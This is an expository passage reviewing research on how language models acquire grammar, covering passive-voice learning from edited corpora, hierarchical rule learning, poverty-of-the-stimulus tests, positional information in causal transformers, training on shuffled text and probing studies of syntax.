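To test entrenchment, Leong and Linzen made ordinary verbs as rare in the passive, relative to the active, as the exceptional ones. Their training text contained 3,288 active sentences in which "drop" had an object, and 1,143 passive ones. For "last", a parser counted 723 active sentences and 4 passive ones, a ratio of about 181 to 1. They matched this ratio by deleting sentences with "drop" until 3,253 active and 18 passive ones remained. They did the same for every pairing of four ordinary verbs ("carry", "drop", "hit", "push") with three exceptional ones ("last", "cost", "resemble"), and trained five new models on each of the 12 edited corpora.

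The passive drop of the edited verb increased in all 12 cases, by 2 to 4 points of log-probability. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the passive became roughly 7 to 55 times less probable relative to the active. The passive drop did not change significantly for verbs whose sentences the researchers had not edited.

But the edited verbs rarely became as unacceptable in the passive as the verbs they imitated. "Hit" matched "resemble" only because the drop in acceptability from active to passive unexpectedly shrank for "resemble". Frequency also doesn't correctly predict how the exceptional verbs rank. "Resemble" had the most extreme ratio of active to passive uses, 1,373 to 1, yet its passive was more acceptable than those of "last" and "cost" in both human judgments and model scores.

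The matching was imperfect too. All four supposed passives of "last" were parser errors, such as "It's lasted 75 years". So the edited corpus kept 18 passives of "drop", most of them presumably genuine, even though "last" had none. Removing every passive of "drop" might have had a larger effect.

### Changing what a verb applies to

To test affectedness, Leong and Linzen replaced ordinary verbs in active sentences with exceptional ones, so that a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water instead of dropping it. This gave "last" the kinds of subjects and objects that "drop" has. To keep the frequency of "last" constant, they deleted an equal number of its original active sentences. They replaced 30% of a verb's transitive active sentences in one set of corpora and 70% in another, and added no passives.

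| Change in average passive drop | 30% replaced | 70% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional verbs in new contexts | −1.25 | −2.53 |
| Verbs not involved in the replacement | −0.19 | −0.16 |

Passives of the exceptional verbs became more acceptable to the models, although the training text contained no new examples of them. The difference between the 30% and 70% conditions was not statistically significant. The effect was consistent for "cost" and "resemble" but not for "last", perhaps because "last" usually has no object, as in "benefits that last longer". Even the larger replacement changed only 9.1% of the uses of "last", compared with 46.4% for "resemble".

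This experiment shows that a verb's active contexts influence its passive, but it doesn't isolate affectedness. Putting "cost" into sentences written for "drop" makes the two verbs alike in many ways, including their topics and the prepositions that follow them. A model could start to treat "cost" like "drop" without representing whether the object changes.

### Inventing a verb

In the last experiment, Leong and Linzen added an invented verb to the corpus, always in the active voice. They used GPT-4o, a much larger language model, to write 2,000 sentences in which the object is strongly affected ("The thief robbed the jewelry store") and 2,000 in which it is not ("The property bordered the national park"). They then replaced the original verb with the invented one in anywhere from 0 to 2,000 sentences of one kind. The remaining sentences kept their original verbs, so the corpus stayed the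 same size.

The invented verb's passive drop grew as the models saw the verb more often in the active. This is the clearest evidence for entrenchment, because the verb was new to the models and never appeared in the passive. It also fits the contrast between "defenestrate" and "last", since a few active uses count against the passive much less than a thousand do.

The affectedness hypothesis predicts a smaller passive drop for a verb that appears with strongly affected objects. The drop was slightly larger instead (p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). Leong and Linzen count this as support for affectedness, even though the direction of the effect contradicts their prediction. The result is also hard to interpret because they tested each model only on new sentences of the kind it had trained on, so the difference may come from the test sentences and not from what the models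 had learned about the verb.

They conclude that entrenchment and affectedness contribute independently, because they found no significant interaction between them. The evidence for entrenchment is strong, but the evidence for affectedness comes mainly from the replacement experiment, where other similarities between the verbs could explain the result.

Leong and Linzen also think the two factors may not explain the whole difference between verbs like "last" and verbs like "drop". They suggest that a learner may notice when speakers choose an alternative. Someone who keeps hearing "Two hours were required for the meeting" when "by the meeting" would also make sense may conclude that people avoid "by" for a reason. Nobody has yet tested this by editing a corpus.

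### Why edit the corpus?

A probe could show whether a finished model's hidden states encode how often a verb is passive, or whether its objects are usually affected by the action. But probing can't determine which of these properties led the model to avoid "was lasted by". They are correlated in the training text, so a model that learned from only one might still encode both.

Researchers can test how passives in the training text affect a model by deleting some and training a new model on the edited text. The original and edited models have the same architecture and training objective, and nearly all of their training text is the same. If the passive of "drop" becomes less probable after researchers delete its passives, while the passives of other verbs stay as probable as before, the deletion is the likely cause. Training several models from different random starts helps researchers distinguish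 an effect of the deletion from chance variation. They can't run this experiment on children because they can't control everything a child hears.

Corpus experiments depend on finding the right sentences, and parsers miss some. They are also slow, as each of Leong and Linzen's models took two days to train. They can establish that passives missing from the training text affect a model's behaviour, but not which hidden states carry that information.

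### The contribution of the learner

Different learners can also learn different rules from the same text. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial sentences that fit two rules equally well. The *linear* rule depends on word order, and the *hierarchical* rule depends on how words group into phrases.

In one task, the model had to make active sentences passive, for example by turning "some tyrannosaurus entertained your quail" into "your quail was entertained by some tyrannosaurus". A model could learn to move the object to the front, or to move the second noun. Both rules work here, but they give different results for "the zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans", where the second noun is "yak" and the object is "orangutans". The training data included such sentences only as text to copy, never with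 their passives.

Another task was to change a sentence from past tense to present. "My zebras by the yak swam" should become "my zebras by the yak swim", because the verb agrees with "zebras". A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun writes "swims". The other three tasks were forming questions in English, forming questions in German, and choosing the right verb form in a single present-tense sentence.

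The researchers compared five training objectives. In language modelling, the loss covers every word of both the original sentence and its transformed version. In sequence-to-sequence training, the method behind the translation systems of 2016, it covers only the output. The other objectives were:

- predicting only the output, but with a single network instead of an encoder and a decoder
- choosing one label for the sentence, such as the verb that should begin the question
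- filling in blanks at chosen positions

Nearly all the models mastered sentences like those in training. On sentences that separate the two rules, only the models trained on language modelling did well on every task. They averaged about 75% on tense and on English questions, and some reached 100%. Models often learned the rule long after they had mastered the training sentences.

The sequence-to-sequence model also scored well on tense, but probably through a shortcut. The first noun in these sentences is always the main subject, so a model can succeed by making the verb agree with that noun. A linear probe recovered word categories, such as singular noun, with 99% accuracy from the language model's final layer but only 50% from the sequence-to-sequence model's.

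Researchers found by pruning that a language model can contain both the hierarchical rule and the linear rule at once. They took a half-trained model that formed 30% of the difficult questions correctly and switched off some of its attention heads. With one set of heads left on, the model scored 100% on these questions. With another set, it scored 0%, as the linear rule would. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a set that followed the linear rule.

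### Simplicity and varied sentences

Ahuja and colleagues suspect that language modelling favours the hierarchical rule because it requires an account of the whole sentence. A linear rule may be the simplest way to place one word, but phrases may be the simplest way to describe all the words together. They tested this idea on the single-sentence agreement task by comparing grammars $G$ that could have produced the data $D$:

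$$\log p(G \mid D) = \log p(D \mid G) + \log p(G) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right measures how well the grammar fits the data, and the second is higher for grammars with fewer categories and rules. The table gives their sum, so the best grammar is the one whose sum is closest to zero. A "sentence type" is a sequence of word categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb.

| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
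|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −1,235 | −220 |
| Any category can follow any other | −2,355 | −172 |
| A list of memorised sentence types | −5,141 | −311 |

With 120 types, the hierarchical grammar is best, and transformers trained on such data chose the correct main verb in nearly 100% of the difficult cases. With 12 types, the cruder grammar that lets any category follow any other is best, and the transformers scored about 50%, showing no preference for either rule. Both training sets had 50,000 sentences, so the variety of the text mattered, not just the amount. This is a correlation across two datasets and doesn't show that the transformers compute anything like these grammars.

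### Does ordinary text contain enough evidence?

Many linguists argue that children know more about grammar than an unbiased learner could learn from the same experience, and that some of this knowledge must be innate. This argument, known as the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*, has always been hard to test because nobody could say what an unbiased learner would extract from millions of words. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) use language models as stand-ins for such a learner in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*.

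Their example is about the gaps that questions leave. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", "who" belongs in the gap after "with". A gap inside a subject is normally impossible, so "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is wrong. But a second gap, after "annoy", makes the sentence acceptable: "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon." A second gap has a similar effect with "and", as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon."

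Lan and colleagues tested seven models, whose training texts ranged from 8.6 million to about 400 billion tokens. They estimate that a child would need over 36,000 years to hear the largest of these texts. In the first examples, all seven models gave the ungrammatical continuation a higher probability. The researchers then varied the words in thousands of sentences and counted even a slight preference for the grammatical continuation as a success. The best model, GPT-3, succeeded on 40.9% of sentences of the first kind and 71.6% of those with "and".

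The models may have been poor learners, and a better one might have found the evidence. To test this, Lan and colleagues retrained one model on text with many added examples of these constructions, and it improved considerably. This suggests that the natural text was part of the problem, but it shows only that this model could learn from plentiful direct examples, not that every unbiased learner would fail without them. Lan and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because nobody knows exactly what biases these networks have.

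Other researchers find that models learn more from indirect evidence than one might expect. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, tested models on phrases such as "day upon day", in which the two nouns must match. They kept only acceptable phrases that never occurred in the best model's training text of 100 million words. This model still gave the hidden noun an average probability of 81%. A model of the same design trained on 10 million words gave it only 18%.

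They also found that learning depends on how a phrase is used, not merely on how often its words occur. The model learned "let alone" better than "much less", although "much less" was more common in the training text, with 765 occurrences against 439. Only about 100 of those 765 had the relevant meaning, as in "He has not been put on trial, much less found guilty". The rest were ordinary comparisons.

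To study this question, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, assembled text like what children encounter, mostly transcribed speech, and removed the sentences that directly support the correct rule for four constructions. They then tested models on *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is grammatical. They measured how often the models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, with chance at 50%. For comparison, they trained a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four.

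| Construction | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | Four-word model, 10 million | Four-word model, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden gaps | 68.2% | 72.2% | 58.3% | 61.4% |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 60.7% | 56.9% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 52.8% | 65.1% | 45.3% | 43.1% |
| "Wanna" for "want to" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 77.4% | 74.6% |

The transformers beat chance on all four constructions with as little as 10 million words. Restoring the direct evidence at its natural rate made no consistent difference. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that these rules can only come from innate syntax.

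The table supports that conclusion better for some constructions than for others. On "himself" and "herself", the transformer improves with more text while the simple model stays below chance. On yes/no questions, the simple model, which cannot represent the grammar of a whole sentence, does better than the transformer, so a score slightly above 50% may reflect familiar word sequences. The transformer makes no progress on these questions even with 100 million words, whereas children usually master them between ages three and five.

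Much larger models can do better. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test, but it was trained on far more text than any child encounters, so its success doesn't show whether a child's experience is enough. Children also have things these models lack, including intonation, a visible world and adults who rephrase their mistakes.

Finally, Yang and colleagues tried three ways to help small transformers learn. They trained some on nested brackets before English, guided the attention of others with parse trees, and made others focus on recent words early in training to imitate a child's limited memory. These changes improved the models' grammar in general, but none helped consistently with the four constructions.

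## How do models learn word order, even from shuffled text?

Rules such as subject–verb agreement depend on the order of words, but attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine words, takes no account of order. A recurrent network avoids this difficulty by reading words one at a time. In a transformer, the new state of word $t$ is a weighted average over the words it can draw on:

$$y_t = \sum_i a_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ti} = \frac{e^{k_i \cdot q_t}}{\sum_j e^{k_j \cdot q_t}}$$

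The network computes $q_t$ from word $t$, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ from each word $i$. Attention then sums over the words, and a sum is the same in any order. Without position information, "dog" would therefore have the same hidden state in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". Developers usually solve this by adding a *position embedding* to each word's vector, so that the vector for "dog" in second place differs from the vector for "dog" in fifth place.

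### Order without position embeddings

This argument holds for masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, but not for causal language models, which predict the next word and compute each word's state only from that word and the ones before it. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, explains why. Suppose a full stop follows each of the two sentences about the dog and the cat. In the first layer, the full stop's state is computed from the same words in both cases, so it is the same. But "dog" has a different state in each sentence, because one word comes before it in the first and four in the second. The second layer uses these states, so the full stop's state can now differ too. Two layers are enough in principle, while a one-layer model needs position embeddings. Irie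 traces this result, which later researchers rediscovered, to work from 2019.

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) measures how much position embeddings help. It compares models by *perplexity*, which is $e$ to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 13 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

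| Source of position information | Causal model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned position embeddings | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Fixed position embeddings (sine and cosine waves) | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| Penalty on attention to distant words | 12.51 | 4.00 |

The two columns come from different tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column. The causal model, with 1.3 billion weights, hardly needed position embeddings, whereas the masked model failed without them. Smaller causal models lost more. With 125 million weights, the gap between the first and last rows was 2.2 points, compared with 0.6 for the larger model.

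Haviv and colleagues then trained a non-linear probe on each layer to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. In the causal model without position embeddings, the probe was at chance level at the start of the network, but by the middle it was about as accurate as on the model with learned embeddings. Its predictions became less precise further into a text.

In another test, shuffling the words before a chosen token raised the average loss on that token from about 4 to about 11. The model's predictions therefore depend on word order. They may not depend on the absolute positions that the probe recovered, since the model could instead track which words came just before.

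### Where the position information comes from

Haviv and colleagues conjecture that a causal model in effect counts the words before each token. It could do this by spreading attention evenly over all $t$ words so far, which gives each a weight of $1/t$. If every text begins with the same marker, the marker's share of the average shrinks as $t$ grows, and later layers could work out the position from that share.

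Chi and others proposed a different signal in 2023, the variance of the numbers in a hidden state. An average of $t$ unrelated vectors has about $1/t$ of the variance of a single one, so this variance tends to fall as the text goes on.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, point instead to the similarity of nearby states. The state at position 5 averages the same words as the state at position 4, plus one more. If attention is even and the word vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between positions $m$ and $n$, with $m < n$, is

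$$\cos(y_m, y_n) = \sqrt{m/n}$$

This is 0.89 for positions 4 and 5, 0.82 for positions 4 and 6, and 0.50 for positions 4 and 16. For positions 100 and 101 it is 0.995, which may be why Haviv and colleagues' probe became less precise later in a text.

Zuo and colleagues tested this on small causal transformers, before and after training them on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. They counted how often the nearer of two positions had the more similar state, which should happen about half the time by chance. In networks with random weights, the rate was just under half for the input vectors but at least 97% after one layer, so causal attention provides this signal before any training. Training lowered the rate after the first layer to between 80% and 95%.

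Zuo and colleagues also trained probes to predict position from either the similarities or the variance. They trained the probes on the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on 0 to 4, so that the probes could not memorise digits. Similarity worked better than variance in almost every layer. Neither signal gave perfect predictions, although some of the models solved their tasks perfectly, so the researchers doubt that the two signals are the whole explanation.

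### Training on shuffled sentences

Masked models need position embeddings. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested whether these models also need normally ordered text. They shuffled the words within every sentence of 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles, so that no word kept its original place. They trained RoBERTa on the shuffled text, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labelled examples of particular tasks, with the words in normal order.

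The model trained on shuffled text was on average only 3.3 points less accurate than the same model trained on normal text. On PAWS, a test of whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning, it scored 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the normal model. A model trained on normal text without position embeddings scored only 57.2%, about the same as a network with random weights. Sinha and colleagues concluded that masked models succeed mostly by learning which words occur together.

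Their probes gave similar results for some properties. The last column of this table gives the results for training on words drawn at random according to their frequency.

| Property | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 87.8% | 87.9% | 68.5% |
| Top-level structure of the sentence | 78.3% | 70.9% | 61.5% |
| Whether two neighbouring words have been swapped | 81.8% | 58.4% | 57.4% |

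Tense was as easy to read from the shuffled model as from the normal one. This makes sense for English, where "was" and "walked" indicate the past wherever they appear in a sentence. But the shuffled model was barely better than chance at showing whether someone had swapped two words.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the models without training a probe. They hid a verb in Wikipedia sentences that had another noun between the subject and the verb, then compared the probabilities the models gave to its singular and plural forms. The normal model preferred the correct form 91.2% of the time and the shuffled model 59.0%, where chance is 50%. The shuffled model had learned much less grammar, and fine-tuning probably made up for some of the difference. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning examples too, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks.

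### Order that survives shuffling

Removing the position embeddings did far more damage than shuffling the text. This is odd, because position embeddings should be of little use in text without order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, using the models Sinha and colleagues had released.

The researchers gave the models normal sentences and trained two linear probes on the final hidden states. One probe received the states of two words and predicted which word came first. The other predicted a word's position from its state, and they tested it only on words absent from its training data. R-squared is the share of the variation in position that this second probe explained.

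| Model | Which word came first, 2,000 training examples | Same, 10,000 examples | R-squared for position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 81.5% | 80.4% | 0.68 |
| Shuffled text | 66.0% | 71.8% | 0.60 |
| Normal text, no position embeddings | 50.4% | 50.2% | 0.03 |

These results are weaker evidence than they seem because the comparison didn't include a network with random weights. Position embeddings encode each word's position, and even a network with random weights might carry some of that information through to its final layer.

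The position embeddings are better evidence. In the shuffled models, the similarity between two embeddings depended on the distance between their positions, much as in the normal model. If the training text had contained no information about order, the embedding of position 10 should have been no more similar to that of position 11 than to that of position 40. The shuffled text must therefore have contained some evidence about order, and Ravishankar and colleagues identified three sources of it.

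Models could learn word order from shuffled text mainly because Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. A model could predict a hidden piece from the pieces beside it, but only if it could tell which tokens were beside it. Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on 100,000 sentences to compare shuffling before and after the split. Shuffling before the split left more order information in the position embeddings. The large model trained on shuffled text also tended to attend to adjacent tokens from its first layer onwards.

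Short sentences often keep some of their original word pairs when shuffled. If no word may stay in its place, the only shuffles of "thank you all" are "you all thank" and "all thank you", and each preserves a pair. In a random shuffle of $n$ words, two neighbours have a $1/n$ chance of staying together in the same order, or 5% in a sentence of twenty words.

The remaining source of information about word order was a link between sentence length and word choice. "Thank" is common in short sentences, and only long sentences have a thirtieth word, so the words at position 30 differ on average from those at position 3. Shuffling within sentences can't remove this difference.

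Ravishankar and colleagues trained two small models on randomly drawn words to test whether a link between a sentence's length and its words was enough to affect the position embeddings. For the first model, they drew the words of every sentence from the same distribution, and the position embeddings showed no pattern. For the second, they used separate distributions for short and long sentences, and a pattern appeared. A model can learn something about positions from this link, but not which of two words normally comes first.

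### Tasks that need word order

The shuffled model's good scores also depended on the choice of tasks. Ravishankar and colleagues tested it on harder ones, such as working out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." A reader must know who did the explaining, and English shows this only through word order. On WinoGrande, a set of such problems with two possible answers, the normal model scored 62.9%, the shuffled one 55.7% and the one without position embeddings 52.7%.

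On two of the new tasks, shuffling lowered scores by less than 2 points on average, compared with 3.3 points on the older tasks. On the other new tasks, it lowered them by about 8 points, even though the researchers had fine-tuned the models on normally ordered examples. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model only some of what it fails to learn from shuffled text.

The shuffled model learned mostly local structure. A probe could find grammatical links between adjacent words almost as well as in the normal model, but did worse on links between distant words. Position information was also hard to add later. Adding position embeddings just before fine-tuning did not improve the scores of the model that lacked them, apart from a small gain on one task that random noise also produced.

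Factual associations seem to need much less order. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models on analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA". The models trained on shuffled text did about as well as the one trained on normal text. But so did the model trained on randomly drawn words, which had no sentences to learn from, so this test may measure little of what models learn from sentences.

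### Which word orders are hard to learn?

The linguist Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models learn impossible languages as easily as human ones, and so can't teach us anything about language. *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on altered versions of English. This table shows some of the versions, roughly from hardest to easiest. GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into the tokens "books", "he" and "lf".

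| Version | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." |
|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| A fixed shuffle within groups of three | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Complete reversal | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |

Every shuffled version had a higher perplexity than normal English, but reversal made little difference. In another version, a marker for singular or plural came four tokens after the verb instead of directly after it. GPT-2 learned this rule too, but less well. Its *surprisal* (the loss on a single token) was higher at this marker than at one directly after the verb.

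Kallini and colleagues think GPT-2 learns a language more easily when words that help to predict each other are close together. Reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together, whereas most shuffles separate them. The main findings also held for models without position embeddings, so this bias doesn't come from the embeddings alone.

However, the top row of the table isn't evidence of a preference. Twenty different words can be arranged in $20!$ ways, so choosing an order at random can add as much as $\log_2 20! \approx 61$ bits of uncertainty that no model could avoid. The fixed orders are a fairer test because a model could in principle learn to undo them.

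### A single parameter for disorder

Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, used fixed orders in ten European languages and varied the disorder continuously. For each sentence length, they drew one rearrangement $\pi$ and applied it to every sentence of that length. The probability of drawing $\pi$ came from the *Mallows model*:

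$$P(\pi) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\, e^{-\theta\, d(\pi, \pi_0)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original order, and $d$ is the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring words that would restore it. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large positive $\theta$ keeps the original order, a small positive one moves words short distances, and zero makes all orders equally likely. Negative values favour the reversed sentence. For a five-word sentence, treating the two occurrences of "the" as different words, the probabilities are:

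| Order | Swaps | $\theta = 1$ | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the robot paints the cat | 0 | 19.9% | 0.8% | 0.0009% |
| robot the paints cat the | 2 | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.007% |
| cat the paints robot the | 10 | 0.0009% | 0.8% | 19.9% |

The researchers trained 1,400 small causal models from scratch on European Parliament speeches, with 650,000 sentences per language. In all ten languages, surprisal rose as the order became less regular and was highest around $\theta = 0$. Reversed versions had almost the same surprisal as their forward versions. The typical difference was about 6% of the increase caused by irregular order, and it slightly favoured the reversed versions.

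Probability theory explains why reversal need not cost anything. We can calculate the probability of a sentence from either end:

$$\log p(w_1,\ldots,w_n) = \sum_{i} \log p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1}) = \sum_{i} \log p(w_i \mid w_{i+1},\ldots,w_n)$$

A perfect predictor would have the same total surprisal reading forward and backward. Its surprisal would barely rise under the other fixed orders, since they are reversible and add only the information needed to specify one rearrangement per sentence length. The penalty for irregular order must therefore come mainly from the limits of real models. One difficulty is that a model reading from left to right isn't given the sentence's length in advance, so it can't reliably identify which rearrangement applies.

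### Free word order and vocabulary

The five languages usually classified as having free word order (Czech, Latvian, Hungarian, Estonian and Finnish) were not significantly more robust to shuffling than the five classified as having fixed word order (English, French, Portuguese, Swedish and Danish). This may be surprising, since a Czech sentence like "Robot maluje kočku" ("the robot paints the cat") keeps its basic meaning in all six possible orders. The ending of "kočku" marks it as the object wherever it appears.

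Vocabulary predicted surprisal better. Mayer Martins and colleagues measured the share of the text made up of the most frequent words and word pieces, the length of sentences and words, the number of different words, and the number of pieces per word. They used these measures to predict each language's surprisal from the results for the other nine. The predictions explained 97% of the variation in surprisal across all languages and levels of disorder.

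That figure overstates how well the measures explain differences between languages, because the surprisal curves of all ten languages have a similar shape, which a model can predict without knowing anything about a particular language. At a single level of disorder, where only differences between languages count, the measures explained 79% of the variation on average. This is still a strong result, but it comes from ten European languages and doesn't show that vocabulary causes the differences.

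The researchers also compared shuffling whole words with shuffling word pieces. Shuffling pieces raised surprisal more, especially in the Baltic, Slavic and Uralic languages, which tend to have more pieces per word. Shuffling pieces destroys words as well as their order, because it can separate pieces of the same word, such as the "ma" and "luje" of "maluje". This could distort comparisons between languages in studies that shuffle pieces, as Kallini and colleagues did for English.

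### Conflicting results and larger models

Other comparisons across languages gave mixed results. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports no consistent preference for real languages in GPT-2 models trained on nine languages, including English, and on shuffled, reversed and counting-rule versions of each. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports a moderate preference for real languages over versions with fixed shuffles, but little sensitivity to some patterns that human languages usually follow.

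The studies may disagree partly because they test different altered languages. Models predict reversed text almost as well as ordinary text, so a study that includes many reversed languages will find a smaller advantage for real languages than one that uses only thorough shuffles. The results for reversed text also show that ease of prediction is a poor test of whether something is a possible human language.

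Larger models handle some of these changes better. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on altered English. The table shows how much higher their perplexity was on the altered text than on normal English.

| Version | 0.5 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of part of the sentence | +5.5% | +2.9% |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | +21.8% | +17.0% |
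| A new random order for every sentence | +33.6% | +39.3% |

The large models that Jia and colleagues studied had already learned English from ordinary text, so they could learn to convert the altered sentences back into English. The GPT-2 models of Kallini and colleagues had a different task, because they had to learn an altered language from scratch. Jia and colleagues instead argue that large models can master impossible languages because they rely more on meaning and less on grammar. But the gap for random orders cannot close, however large the model is, because nothing in the text predicts the order.

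### Why word order is difficult to remove

Even after a thorough shuffle, the order of English words can usually be guessed from the words themselves. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 passages in which the order of the last seven words was unknown. Out of the 5,040 possible orders, the model gave the highest probability to the true one 83% of the time. When the researchers weighted all the orders by their probability, GPT-2 predicted the next token correctly 36.3% of the time, compared with 38.1% when it was given the true order. When they treated all the orders as equally likely, accuracy fell to 14.3%.

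GPT-2 was trained on ordered text, so this doesn't show that a model trained only on shuffled sentences could recover the order. The passages also came from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, which may have made the task easier. And the most likely order is not always the original one. "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat" has the same words as "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse", and a reader guessing the order will usually choose the second.

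Deleting a property from training text is therefore harder than it looks, as Leong and Linzen also found when they tried to make "drop" as rare in the passive as "last". Shuffling whole words leaves the pieces within each word in order, but shuffling the pieces breaks up the words. Shuffling within sentences preserves the link between a sentence's length and its choice of words. Among the texts Ravishankar and colleagues tried, only one left no pattern in the position embeddings, and its words were all drawn from a single distribution for the whole corpus. But such a text also loses all information about which words occur together, so a model may learn little from it for that reason rather than because it lacks word order.

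## Which grammatical properties do current language models represent, and where?

So far, each experiment has covered a few models and one or two properties. The review by Graichen and colleagues is broader, covering 3,074 results from articles that appeared by the end of July 2025. Of the probing studies it reviewed, 85% had positive results. Another 140 studies examined models' internal workings in other ways, such as by tracing individual attention heads, and 79% of these found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge.

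Behavioural tests give a better idea of which parts of grammar are difficult. The most common benchmark in the review is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 English minimal pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The models averaged 72%, where chance is 50%. The median score was above 85% in every category involving agreement, but below 75% in six others, including argument structure (for example, which verbs can take an object or form a passive) and the use of words like "ever", which usually need a negative or a question. Models therefore seem to handle purely formal grammar better than grammar that depends partly on meaning. Models that did well in one category also tended to do well in the rest.

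English is the only language in 69% of the articles, and BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. The reviewers left out encoder–decoder systems, so their figures don't cover the translation models of the 2010s. They also warn that researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones, which may have inflated the 85%. The overall figures don't separate tense or voice from other properties, so details about those two have to come from individual studies.

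### Tense and number in single words

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) used the same method to probe 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, on sentences from six languages. At every layer, they trained one probe to predict a word's dictionary form and another to predict its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They did this to see whether a model groups "walked" with "walk", which is the same word, or with "jumped", which has the same ending.

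In English, a linear probe identified inflection with roughly 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer. In Turkish, where one word can carry many endings, accuracy was between 80% and 90%. Most errors involved rare forms. Dictionary forms were easy to read from the first layers, but accuracy fell in deeper layers, from 95% to 25% in Turkish.

Selectivity was 40 to 60 points for inflection and close to zero for dictionary forms. The low selectivity for dictionary forms is only weak evidence that models don't represent them. A dictionary form, like a random label, depends almost entirely on the word, so a probe that can learn one can usually learn the other. The high selectivity for inflection is more informative because it suggests that the hidden states of different past-tense words have something in common.

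When a model split a word into pieces, Li and Subramani used the hidden state of the last piece, which often contains the word's ending. Their results show that models keep information about endings through all their layers. The results don't show how well models identify the tense of a word like "put", which looks the same in the present and the past.

### Where in the network

In 56 of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, the researchers reported which layers their probes worked best on, most commonly the middle ones. Other layers usually contained syntactic information too, but in a form that was harder for probes to read.

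The best layer also depends on how much of the sentence a property involves. *Derivational Probing* tested BERT on 50,000 single-clause sentences, such as "The concert caused a major stir." The structure inside phrases like "a major stir" became readable in lower layers than the links between the main verb and the words that depend on it directly. Recovery of the whole parse tree levelled off around the middle of the network. The method can't show whether this information fades in higher layers, because the probe for each layer received a weighted average of that layer and all the layers below it.

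These results are reasonably consistent. A word's ending can be read from the earliest layers, but the model needs several layers to compute the structure of a clause, much as in the translation encoders that Shi and colleagues studied.

The directions in which hidden states vary most are a poor guide to the grammar they contain. Li and Subramani found that a handful of directions accounted for almost all the variation in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. Some hidden-state values in these layers reach about 8,000 in a small Qwen2.5 model, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model. Probes could still read inflection from these layers, but a plot like Sutskever and colleagues' could easily fail to show it.

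### Why grammaticality differs from probability

Whether a sentence is grammatical is another unlabelled property. Probability is not a reliable measure of it, because an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table." The verb should agree with "key", but people often make this mistake, so the sentence is far more probable than many correct sentences that are longer or use rarer words.

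Suppose every word in that sentence has a surprisal of 3 bits, except for the wrong verb, which has 10. The nine words total 34 bits. A grammatical sentence of 18 words at 3 bits each totals 54, so it is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times less probable. Dividing by length corrects this, because the ungrammatical sentence averages 3.8 bits per word and the grammatical one averages 3. But if rare words raise the grammatical sentence's average to 4 bits, the ungrammatical one scores better again.

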